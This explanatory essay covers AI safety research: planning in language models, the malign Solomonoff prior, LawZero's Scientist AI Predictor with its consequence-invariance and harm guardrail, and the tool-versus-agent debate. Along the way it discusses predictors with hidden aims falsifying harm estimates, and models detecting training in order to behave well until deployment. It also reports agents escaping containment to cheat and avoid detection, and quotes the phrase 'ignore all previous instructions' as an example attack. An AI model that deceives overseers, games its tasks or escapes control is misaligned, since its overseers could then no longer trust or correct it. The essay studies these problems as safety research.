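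Researchers have begun to look for planning inside trained networks. Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, and *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions similar research on block-moving games. In language models, the simplest tests involve a single word. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "a" or "an" and then a job. If the job is "accountant" with probability 0.8 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2, an accurate predictor should give "an" a probability of 0.8. To do this, it has to work out which jobs are likely to follow before it predicts the article.

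Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this wouldn't count as planning because the model would write "is" next anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used auxiliary networks to break each model's internal activity into features, most of which are meant to represent a single concept. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it should, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When they switched off features such as the one for "accountant", models did worse on "an" sentences they had got right. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved results on "an" sentences the models had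 got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a" sentences, probably because "a" is the usual answer and needs no planning.

Rhyming requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it. When the researchers altered that representation, the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to fit it.

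Finding the coming rhyme in a model's internal state does not prove that the model uses that state to produce the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the break between two lines. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the swap did almost nothing, because the model was still relying on the last word of the first line.

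The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 completions each, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Both papers study plans that end within a line or so of text, which puts them no lower than the middle row of the table. Neither tested whether a model would change anything outside the text to make its predictions come true. Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used post-trained models, so the planning they found may not come from learning to predict alone.

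### World models without goals

Planning well requires knowing what actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this for agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem was about agents that cope with changes in their environment. In the new one, a goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Someone who sees only how the agent acts when given various goals can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

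√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The mouse on the ice has a 0.25 chance of slipping. If δ is 0.1 and the mouse can handle sequences of 11 subgoals, the error is at most 0.20. This bound falls to 0.065 with 101 subgoals and to 0.02 with 1,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it attempts. For example, an experimenter could reward the mouse either for slipping at most 20 times in 100 runs or for slipping more than 20 times, and infer its choice from its first move. A competent mouse will choose "more than 20". If the experimenter keeps raising the number, the mouse will switch at around 25, which reveals that its chance of slipping on each run is about 25%.

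Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Their proof assumes the agent can observe its whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of it. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

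The proof derives the world model from the agent's goal and policy, so it doesn't show the reverse, that anything with a good world model is an agent. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and other methods infer a goal from a model and a policy, but a model alone determines neither. The same 0.25 chance of slipping could be in the model of a mouse that seeks cheese, a mouse that avoids it, or a program that only prints that chance. It may still be easy to turn a model into an agent, because someone with an accurate model can work out a good policy for any well-defined goal without further practice in the environment.

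### Hypotheses that contain agents

An inner optimizer is part of the predictor's own machinery. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could also arise within a predictor's hypotheses about where its data come from. He considered an idealised predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, however long the program takes to run. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then averages the programs' predictions by weight to predict what comes next.

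In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) uses the example of predicting what a person will type. One program simulates our universe and picks out that person's typing. Another simulates a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve and, in turn, simulate ours. These beings might realise that someone could be using their world to make predictions. They could then make their world's output match the typing for years and change it at a moment that matters, such as when the people using the predictor are deciding what program to run next. Xu roughly estimates that specifying a universe like this might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes.

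The honest program saves bits by leaving out the beings, but it has to specify which of a vast number of possible data streams to reproduce. The beings would instead look for streams that inform important decisions. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves their program about 50 bits. If their program otherwise needs 30 bits more than the honest one, it comes out 20 bits shorter and has about a million times the weight. If it otherwise needs 70 bits more, the honest program has the greater weight by the same factor.

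Critics have disputed several steps. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen objected that the beings could not know which features of their world the program reads out, since nothing they observe depends on it. Christiano answered that they could write their message in many places at once. These places would only need to be more likely than a random camera on Earth to be read out. Cohen and Hutter add that a program could sample important data streams directly, which would be simpler than first evolving beings who decide to do it. If it were not simpler, they say, we should believe that such beings have been feeding us our own experiences.

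Another objection is that no computer can run the idealised predictor. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings could not run it either, and that any version people used in practice would favour fast programs, whereas a universe that simulates other universes is extremely slow. One reply is that practical predictors are rarely as efficient as they could be, so a search for good hypotheses might turn up an inner optimizer, a more efficient predictor with aims of its own. Matolcsi (2024) also thinks the argument does not really depend on the Solomonoff prior and that a more general one can replace it.

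In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. The idealised predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star. It may therefore assign too much probability to a hypothesis about beings who care only about inhabited planets. But these beings would have to evolve fairly quickly in a simple universe, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

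That seems a reasonable guess about networks trained on weather or text, which do not search through universes. Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to the advanced systems people eventually build. In principle, though, the argument describes a predictor that has no goals and only weighs explanations by their length, but whose answer at a crucial moment still depends on what somebody else wants.

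## LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published the fullest account so far of how developers could train a predictor without giving it goals from human text, reward or a hidden search process. Nobody has built the system yet. The paper sets out requirements, assumptions and a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous version. In the design, a network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and ordinary program code called the Scaffold surrounds it. The Scaffold selects which queries the Predictor receives and which of its answers to release.

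### What people said and what is true

LawZero wants its Predictor, on reading "the canal ice is thick enough for skating", to learn that somebody wrote it and to work out whether it is true. A language model that reads the sentence in enough places learns to write it. To get the Predictor to learn differently, a step called contextualization converts all the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proved statement. A communication act states that a named source said or wrote something, and gives the date and place. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts, and Bengio (2025) explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that even the claims in scientific papers do.

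A communication act can be true even when its content is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Society made that claim in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would repeat the claim, but the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make it.

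The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, an unknown that the Predictor has to infer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the canal ice is thick enough to skate on. A skate-hire shop advertises that it is thick enough on 90% of the days when this is true and 80% of the days when it is false. The city's inspector says so on 80% of the days when it is true and 10% of the days when it is false. The chance that the shop makes the claim is then 0.85, which is the number a system needs to imitate the shop. A skater needs the chance that the ice is thick enough given the claim, which is 0.45/0.85, or only about 0.53. If the inspector independently says the same, that chance rises to 0.36/0.40, or 0.90.

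The design handles goals in human text the same way. A clerk's false threat to sue becomes a record that the clerk made the threat. From such records, the Predictor can learn how often clerks make false threats and whether clients pay, without learning to make threats itself. LawZero expects this to weaken a common attack on language models, since "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that somebody wrote it.

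People could still use the Predictor to imitate a writer. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could recover a language model's next-word probabilities from a good Predictor by asking how likely the clerk was to have written each possible next word. A program could then write the clerk's letter by sampling from those probabilities, as a language model does. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict users to questions about facts and bar questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug.

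It is harder to teach the Predictor what "X is true" means in politics or everyday life, where nearly all the records are communication acts. During training, the Predictor must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a record shows that someone claimed X. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will usually favor facts as explanations because one fact can explain many claims. Thick ice, for instance, would explain the inspector's notice, the shop's advertisement and a hundred photographs of skaters. But a popular myth can also explain many claims, so the assumption depends on having enough measurements to distinguish facts from myths. The paper leaves the method of contextualization for later work.

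### The target of training

The calculation about the ice is a small example of Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis explains the evidence. The Predictor's hypotheses are causal models, programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others, and shorter programs start with more weight. If P₀ is this starting distribution and D the fixed set of training records, the right answer to question *y* in context *x* is the posterior probability

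P(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D).

The training penalty is zero only if the Predictor answers every question with the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it has no separate step for deciding what to report. It can still be wrong: if the records contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior may imply that it is fairly safe, and a perfectly trained Predictor will give the same answer.

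No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the network approximates it with help from a second trained component, the Explainer. If the question is whether a skating race will take place on Saturday, the Explainer might suggest considering whether the ice will be thick enough. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to thick ice, 0.8 to the race if the ice is thick, and 0.05 to the race if it isn't, the combined answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. The full system would average over several such sets of suggestions. It could also show them to the user to support its answer, as a mathematician might sketch a proof to support a conjecture.

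The Explainer selects what to consider, but the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call them the generator and the estimator, therefore require strict neutrality only from the estimator. The generator may even produce self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly.

### What training may not reward

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true. Consequence-invariance is meant to ensure that training never teaches the Predictor to influence outcomes to make its own predictions come true.

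The basic rule, Requirement 3.36, covers the training penalty, the method of updating the network, and the choice between checkpoints (versions of the network saved during training). None of these may contain a signal that "rewards, penalizes, ranks, or selects a Predictor" because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects have already happened or someone predicts or wants them.

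| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Training the Predictor to say what would follow from releasing an answer | Yes |
| Penalising it because people used an answer to cause harm | No |
| Rewarding answers that a simulation expects to have good effects | No |
| Comparing checkpoints on the fixed training records | Yes |
| Releasing several checkpoints and keeping the one with the best record | No |
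| Adding what happened after release to the records for a later training run | Yes |

A developer who kept whichever released checkpoint best predicted the shipyard's share price would unintentionally select for influence on that price. The ban on choosing between released checkpoints prevents this, but it is easy to overlook because the choice involves no reinforcement learning.

The rule also forbids training the Predictor to prefer safe outcomes. A Predictor that adjusts its answers to prevent harm is choosing them for their effects, and its users can no longer trust its harm estimates. LawZero leaves preventing harm to the Scaffold.

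The method loses some accuracy because developers may not use a forecaster's record after release to choose a checkpoint. That record is useful evidence, and for questions such as rain, the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Instead, the developers have to add the new weather to the records and train again. When LawZero announced the paper, it said there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which seems too strong.

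Retraining also brings back some of the feedback that the rule removes. One online critic of the 2025 version of Scientist AI worried that the system could pass information to itself through its effects on the world, which would then appear in the next round of training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current training run gives no reward for influencing later data, and that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. But LawZero could still respond to a version's effects. It would have good reason to withdraw a version that had caused harm and bring back an older one, though it would then be selecting predictors by their consequences. The rule applies to the training process, and it is not obvious whether withdrawing a version would count as part of that process.

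### Swapping one future for another

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. It uses a reshuffling of possible futures, written σ, that leaves the past alone and only exchanges futures to which the starting distribution gives equal probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such reshuffling,

Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*).

An invariant predictor gives the same answer if someone exchanges the futures throughout the question. A training penalty is invariant if it is the same for a predictor and its reshuffled version, and a training process is invariant if it is equally likely to make the corresponding update to each. The design requires the penalty and the process to be invariant, but not the Predictor at every stage, because a half-trained network will make mistakes that are uneven across futures. The paper proves that the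 exact posterior is invariant. A predictor that always answers 0.5 is also invariant, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy.

The paper's main example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 causes the actual chance to match it. The Predictor can therefore steer the counter without being wrong. For example, it can keep the counter near 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the counter is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

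When left and right are exchanged, a step right from 3 becomes a step left from −3, so an invariant predictor must give both the same probability. The predictor that steers towards 5 fails this test because it gives the first a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25. But a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because it gives both a probability of 0.25. Bengio and colleagues point out that invariance doesn't rule out this kind of steering. It would if the counter moved around a circle from a random starting point, because then no position would be special.

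Few outcomes that people care about have such an exact mirror image. A future in which LawZero receives a thousand more computers differs in many ways from one in which it does not, and the definition protects only against steering between futures that some reshuffling can exchange. The paper does not analyse how many such reshufflings exist in realistic cases, and it acknowledges that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour. It argues informally that any penalty rewarding preferred outcomes would violate the mathematical definition, but the exact relationship between the definition and Requirement 3.36 remains open.

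### "Suppose this answer were released"

Some critics of the 2025 version objected that a system that predicts as if its answers had no effect, or as if it did not exist, will often be wrong. The 2026 design has the Predictor account for its influence. It must learn in training to answer questions of the form "What is the probability of a rise, supposing that the system released 0.9?"

The supposition is an intervention, as in an experiment. Someone who hears an oracle announce a 0.9 chance of a rise might conclude that the company had a good year, since the oracle probably saw evidence of it. But if they only imagine setting the announcement to 0.9, they learn nothing about the past year and should change only their expectations about what traders will do next. No training signal may pass from the predicted effects of an announcement back to the Predictor that made it. In Treutlein and Hudson's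 results, this kind of stop-gradient leads to fixed points instead of the lowest penalty.

The Scaffold then looks for a fixed point, here an announcement *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, supposing that the system releases *q*).

For the shipyard, this rules out announcing 1 and leaves only 0.5. When there are several fixed points, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

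In the bank run example, the outcome depends on how the Scaffold chooses among the fixed points, which are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A Scaffold that prefers less harm will announce 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the least committal prediction about the future. This most naturally means the fixed point closest to 0.5, which is 0.6, so a run would be more likely than not. Indifference to outcomes is a good property in the Predictor, but few people would want it in a Scaffold that chooses which self-fulfilling prediction to publish.

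When no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can release whichever number comes closest to being true. For Hudson's intensive care patient, that number is exactly 70%, which is also what a forecaster minimising its penalty would announce. The patient then gets no extra care. The designers would need to add a criterion about harm here too.

All of this depends on the Predictor answering the suppositions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues called an open problem in March 2026. The July paper suggests creating toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training records. This might work for simple cases, but developers cannot test in advance how a whole market would react to a new and widely trusted oracle.

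### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system gives none. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 0.55, but it also estimates a 0.30 chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The Scaffold therefore returns "noprediction".

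The guardrail compares the two risks by their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk without an answer were 0.02, an invented figure, the log-odds would rise from −3.89 to −0.85, an increase of 3.04. The system withholds an answer if the increase reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would stop an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million, because the log-odds rise by 1.1. It would allow an answer that raises the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of only 0.4 in log-odds, even though that answer adds far more expected harm. Designers could lower the threshold or also limit the absolute increase, but the published rule alone is lenient when the risk is already high.

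The rule also assumes that silence is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. For example, a patient could be harmed if an emergency doctor asks about a drug interaction and gets no answer. Silence can also reveal information. If a chemist submits twenty recipes and the system answers "0.01" to nineteen and "noprediction" to one, the chemist can guess which one to try.

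LawZero defines "care" only by whether consequences influence a system's outputs, so the guarded system cares about them. Its estimate for the toxin is 0.55 whatever the user plans to do, but it withholds that number from the user because of the possible consequences of sharing it. Bengio and colleagues agree that the guarded system is "intentionally consequence-sensitive", but they see no contradiction because they attribute the sensitivity to the Scaffold and consider the Predictor disinterested.

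They also write that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, for example when a Scaffold consults an untrusted AI agent as well as the guardrail. LawZero's definition of care applies even to a system that contains no agent and only answers questions. Such a system has very limited agency. It can speak or stay silent, and it pursues a goal that its designers wrote down. Even so, the public would interact with the guarded system, and "disinterested" describes only the Predictor inside it.

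### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail is only as reliable as the Predictor's estimates of harm. If the Predictor had a hidden aim, it could output a low risk estimate whenever a harmful answer served that aim. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this increase using the honest posterior.

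Their main theorem says that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of the two factors sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training penalty, so that those in the same band are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies a band's share of dangerous Predictors.

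The figures in this example are invented.

| Band | Dangerous share before training | Largest possible share if C_bad is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor predictors | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 million |
| Good predictors | 4 in a billion | 1 in 5 million |

C_bad is 50 and R_shell is 4 in a billion, so the bound is 1 in 5 million. Training may move networks from the upper band to the lower one, but whatever the final mixture, the overall share cannot exceed the larger of the two bands' shares. This is essentially the whole proof. If C_bad were 250 million, the bound would be 1 and would be uninformative.

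The proof never uses consequence-invariance, but the requirement matters because it gives a reason to expect C_bad to be small. If nothing in training distinguishes dangerous Predictors by their effects, training can favour them only through some other property they happen to share.

### Rare before training

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that can harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio made a similar calculation about Go in the talk. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with a probability of 10^−200.

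These numbers are much less reassuring if the errors have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in a million contains a process that lowers every estimate of harm from the chatbot. All 10,000 errors then occur together, and the dangerous share is at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But a hidden inner optimizer, which is the main worry, would be a common cause of this kind, so a calculation that assumes independent errors is little help in assessing it.

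Rarity among random networks is also weak protection by itself. Networks that excel at Go or weather forecasting are vanishingly rare too, but training finds them because the training signal favors them. The argument therefore depends mostly on C_bad.

An appendix to the paper breaks the bound into four terms. In each band, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most e raised to their sum. Three terms raise the bound: how well features visible to training, such as the size of its updates, distinguish dangerous Predictors; how strongly random starting networks are biased towards danger; and the logarithm of the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The fourth term lowers the bound and reflects the rarity of any one such pattern. With invented values of 20, 5, 30 and −100, the bound is e^−45, or about 3 in 10²⁰. If the last term were −60, it would be e^−5, or about 0.7%.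 Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to be by far the largest in magnitude, because a Predictor answers an astronomical number of questions and only a few of them matter for a given harm. They accept that it could shrink drastically if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the training penalty.

### What rests on assumption

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given the definitions and a finite C_bad |
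| Exchanging equally likely futures leaves the exact posterior unchanged | Proved |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | Argued informally |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Argued informally |
| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning on new topics | Assumed |
| The guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment if the Predictor matched the posterior | Assumed |

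Nobody has measured either factor in the bound, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar penalties. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. The search could miss dangerous networks, however, so finding none would not establish the claim.

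The last assumption in the table is easy to underestimate, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. Suppose its threshold is 1 and ten answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9. The guardrail will release all ten. If their effects add up, the total increase is 9, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a fixed limit on the total risk from the system's answers, but leave the details for later.

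A simpler result uses neither C_bad nor R_shell, so readers can accept it even if they doubt that C_bad is small. In the limit of unlimited training, the Predictor matches the posterior, and the guarded system is as safe as a perfectly honest one. But the result applies only in that limit, which no actual Predictor can fully reach.

### Hidden aims and unspoken knowledge

Most of the published criticism concerns the 2025 version of the proposal, and the 2026 paper responds to several of those objections. One is that an inner optimizer could arise even if training never rewards having goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to either show up in the Explainer's reasoning, which people can inspect, or produce a coordinated pattern of false harm estimates. Training penalises such errors, and the bound covers any that remain.

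This makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't resolve it. If a general drive for accuracy is easier to learn than a restrained one, ease of learning is one of the accidental properties that could make C_bad large. The paper argues that once every explicit signal about consequences is removed, any remaining route to danger would be a coincidence. That seems a good reason to think such a route is unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is one in a billion or one in ten.

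The posterior itself could also be malign, as in Christiano's argument about beings who tamper with a predictor's data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can model a malicious agent without being one. If it gave such an agent substantial probability, it would also predict the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. But Christiano's beings would also want the harm estimates to look reassuring. The bound could not reveal this, because it measures honesty against the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on a broad starting distribution, which should give hypotheses involving such beings very little weight.

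A network can also have knowledge that it does not express, and researchers call the problem of getting at it "eliciting latent knowledge." The paper's partial solution is to have the Predictor reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, which anyone can then ask it about. Bengio claims that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor may fail to report something it could have worked out, but will be right when it is confident that a statement is true. If the Predictor is unsure whether an action is harmful, the guardrail can refuse the action.

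Harm is usually uncertain, so the Predictor can rarely be confident that it will or will not happen. Bengio therefore proposes asking whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. The data determine the answer to this question, so the Predictor can be confident about it. The guarantee holds only in the limit and for typical questions. The Predictor may still be confidently wrong on rare questions, and a user trying to get past the guardrail would look for those.

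An audience member asked Bengio which part might prove hardest, and he said it might be keeping the meaning of the latent statements from drifting. The Predictor might come to treat "the ice is thick enough" as "the inspector would say that the ice is thick enough". The two statements agree on nearly every record but differ when someone bribes the inspector. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this drift with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about the fact or the claim, and by checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

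Another critic of the 2025 version argued that passive data can never establish what causes what, so a system that does not act will lose to systems that experiment. The training records can include experiments that other people ran, which partly answers the objection. Where two theories fit all the records equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system should average over both and have no drive to find out which is right. It will therefore know less than an AI that can run its own tests. This is a reasonable limitation for a system meant to have no goals for the world, and a human scientist can still do the experiment.

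*AI Safety* (2026) endorses the 2026 design's separation of prediction from goal-seeking but calls for partly independent controls around the Predictor. Such controls make sense because the same network produces both the answers and the estimates of the harm they might do, so a single fault could corrupt both.

### No results for the Predictor yet

LawZero has not reported any experiments on the Predictor. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence had been affected. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish blanking from noise using examples in the prompt.

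This has some bearing on hidden aims, because developers sometimes blank out parts of a network during training to make it more robust. A network that detects this could identify that it is in training, whatever the data look like, and behave well until training ends. The experiment does not show that any model does this, but it suggests that developers of a Predictor should avoid leaving such traces in training.

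According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that watches other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions that are too risky. Whether the safety argument in the July paper applies to these products depends on how LawZero trains them. The argument is about a network that starts from random parameters and learns only from contextualized records. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could instead retrain an existing language model on LawZero's objective, which would be far cheaper. But such a model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so the argument that dangerous networks are rare before training would no longer apply.

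## A program that queries a predictor and chooses actions

A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists the actions it can take, queries the predictor for the probability of reaching the goal if it takes each one, and carries out the action for which that probability is highest. Then it adds the result to the predictor's input and repeats the process.

Suppose an office wants a client to pay an overdue invoice within 30 days, and its program can do three things. The probabilities are invented.

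| Action | Chance that the client pays | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Phone the client | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Falsely threaten to sue | 0.9 | 0.60 |

A program that queries the predictor only about payment will make the threat. The office's language model came to make threats so often only through reinforcement learning, but this program makes one from the start, based on honest answers to a question that looks harmless. If its designers also make it query the risk of harm and rule out any action with a risk above 0.05, it phones instead. If nobody answers, the program records that and queries the predictor again. A second call might now have a 0.2 chance of success and a reminder still 0.3, so the program would send the reminder.

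In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio combined both goals in one question, asking how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. If payment and harm are independent, the probabilities are about 0.30 for the reminder, 0.49 for the phone call and 0.36 for the threat. The program still chooses the phone call, but if the office had no phone it would choose the threat, because a high chance of payment can offset a high risk of harm when both are combined in a single probability. A separate limit on harm, as in LawZero's guardrail, avoids this.

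### Which part is the agent?

The causal test from Kenton and colleagues counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Suppose the phone company disconnects the client's line and the program's records show this. The predictor's estimate for phoning then drops to almost zero, and the program sends a reminder instead. The program and predictor together therefore pass the test.

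The predictor also changed its answer, but that does not make it an agent. As with the stock oracle, we can test for agency by changing the effects of its answers without changing the facts it has to predict. For instance, someone could rewrite the program to take the action with the lowest probability. A predictor that wanted the client to pay would then give the threat a low number so that the program still chose it. An honest predictor would still answer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, because each question is about what happens if the program takes that action.

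The program is not an agent by itself either. If random numbers replace the predictor's answers, it chooses at random, whatever its actions do.

| System | What changes | Response | Agent by the causal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | The program now picks the lowest number | Gives the same answers | No |
| Program with random numbers | The phone line goes dead | Still chooses at random | No |
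| Program and predictor | The phone line goes dead | Sends a reminder | Yes |
| Clerk and predictor | The phone line goes dead | Sends a reminder | Yes |

In the last row, a clerk replaces the program. The clerk asks the predictor the same questions and then decides what to do. The verdict on the predictor stays the same, and the clerk was already an agent before anyone installed the predictor, so combining them adds skill without creating a new agent.

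The test gives the same result for a clerk who thinks about every suggestion and one who always follows the suggestion with the highest score, though in practice they are very different. A thoughtful clerk would refuse to make a false threat even if nobody had asked the predictor about harm, while the program makes only the checks in its code. How much safety a person adds depends on how closely they examine the suggestions, and people have disagreed about that since the early arguments over "tool AI".

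### Google Maps and the tool AI debate

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes the passage at length. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool then displays the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. In his view, wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose to build the tool, which has no reason to trick anyone. He thought this should be the default picture of how very capable AI would work.

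Yudkowsky replied that year that route-finding makes the problem look too easy. Programmers can write down travel time as a criterion, and drivers can see whether a route makes sense. A system that looks for a way to cure a disease has to rank a huge number of plans before anyone sees one, so someone still has to specify what makes a plan good. The system also has to select which consequences to include in its summary of a plan. Gwern cites a similar point from Stuart Armstrong, that the summary might leave out a drawback people care about or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

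One response is to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion, considers a medical system that chooses its reports for their effects. It might eliminate a disease by giving the patient a prognosis so frightening that it leads to the patient's death. A tool-like design would choose the treatment first and then describe it accurately. That removes the incentive to manipulate the reader, but the treatment could still be bad.

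*Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all available resources, including the AI itself. If the office's list included "give this program the company's bank account and let it run unattended", an honest predictor might put the chance of payment at 0.95. The program would then choose that action, as would a clerk who followed the list without thinking. In doing so, the program would take more power for itself, as we would expect from instrumental convergence, even though the predictor wants nothing.

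Gwern argues that people will choose agents even if tools are safer, partly because agents are faster. If a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People can also introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

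Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to answer, so with enough data it should do at least as well, and better wherever actions help. It can choose which data to collect, which parts of a problem to spend time on and when to stop. Even Google Maps influences the world, since drivers can cause traffic jams when they all follow its directions to the route that looks fastest.

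By late 2026, Karnofsky's default picture had proved a poor forecast of what companies would build. The agentic training Bengio describes in his September post need not produce a network that estimates how well each option would work before it acts, so there may be no estimates for a programmer to display. Karnofsky's claim that people could build a powerful tool is still open, and LawZero is in effect trying to show that he was right.

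Yudkowsky's warning about specifying goals has held up better. Bengio's post describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents show how much a stated goal can leave out, but they are weak evidence about what a tool would recommend, because developers had trained those systems to act.

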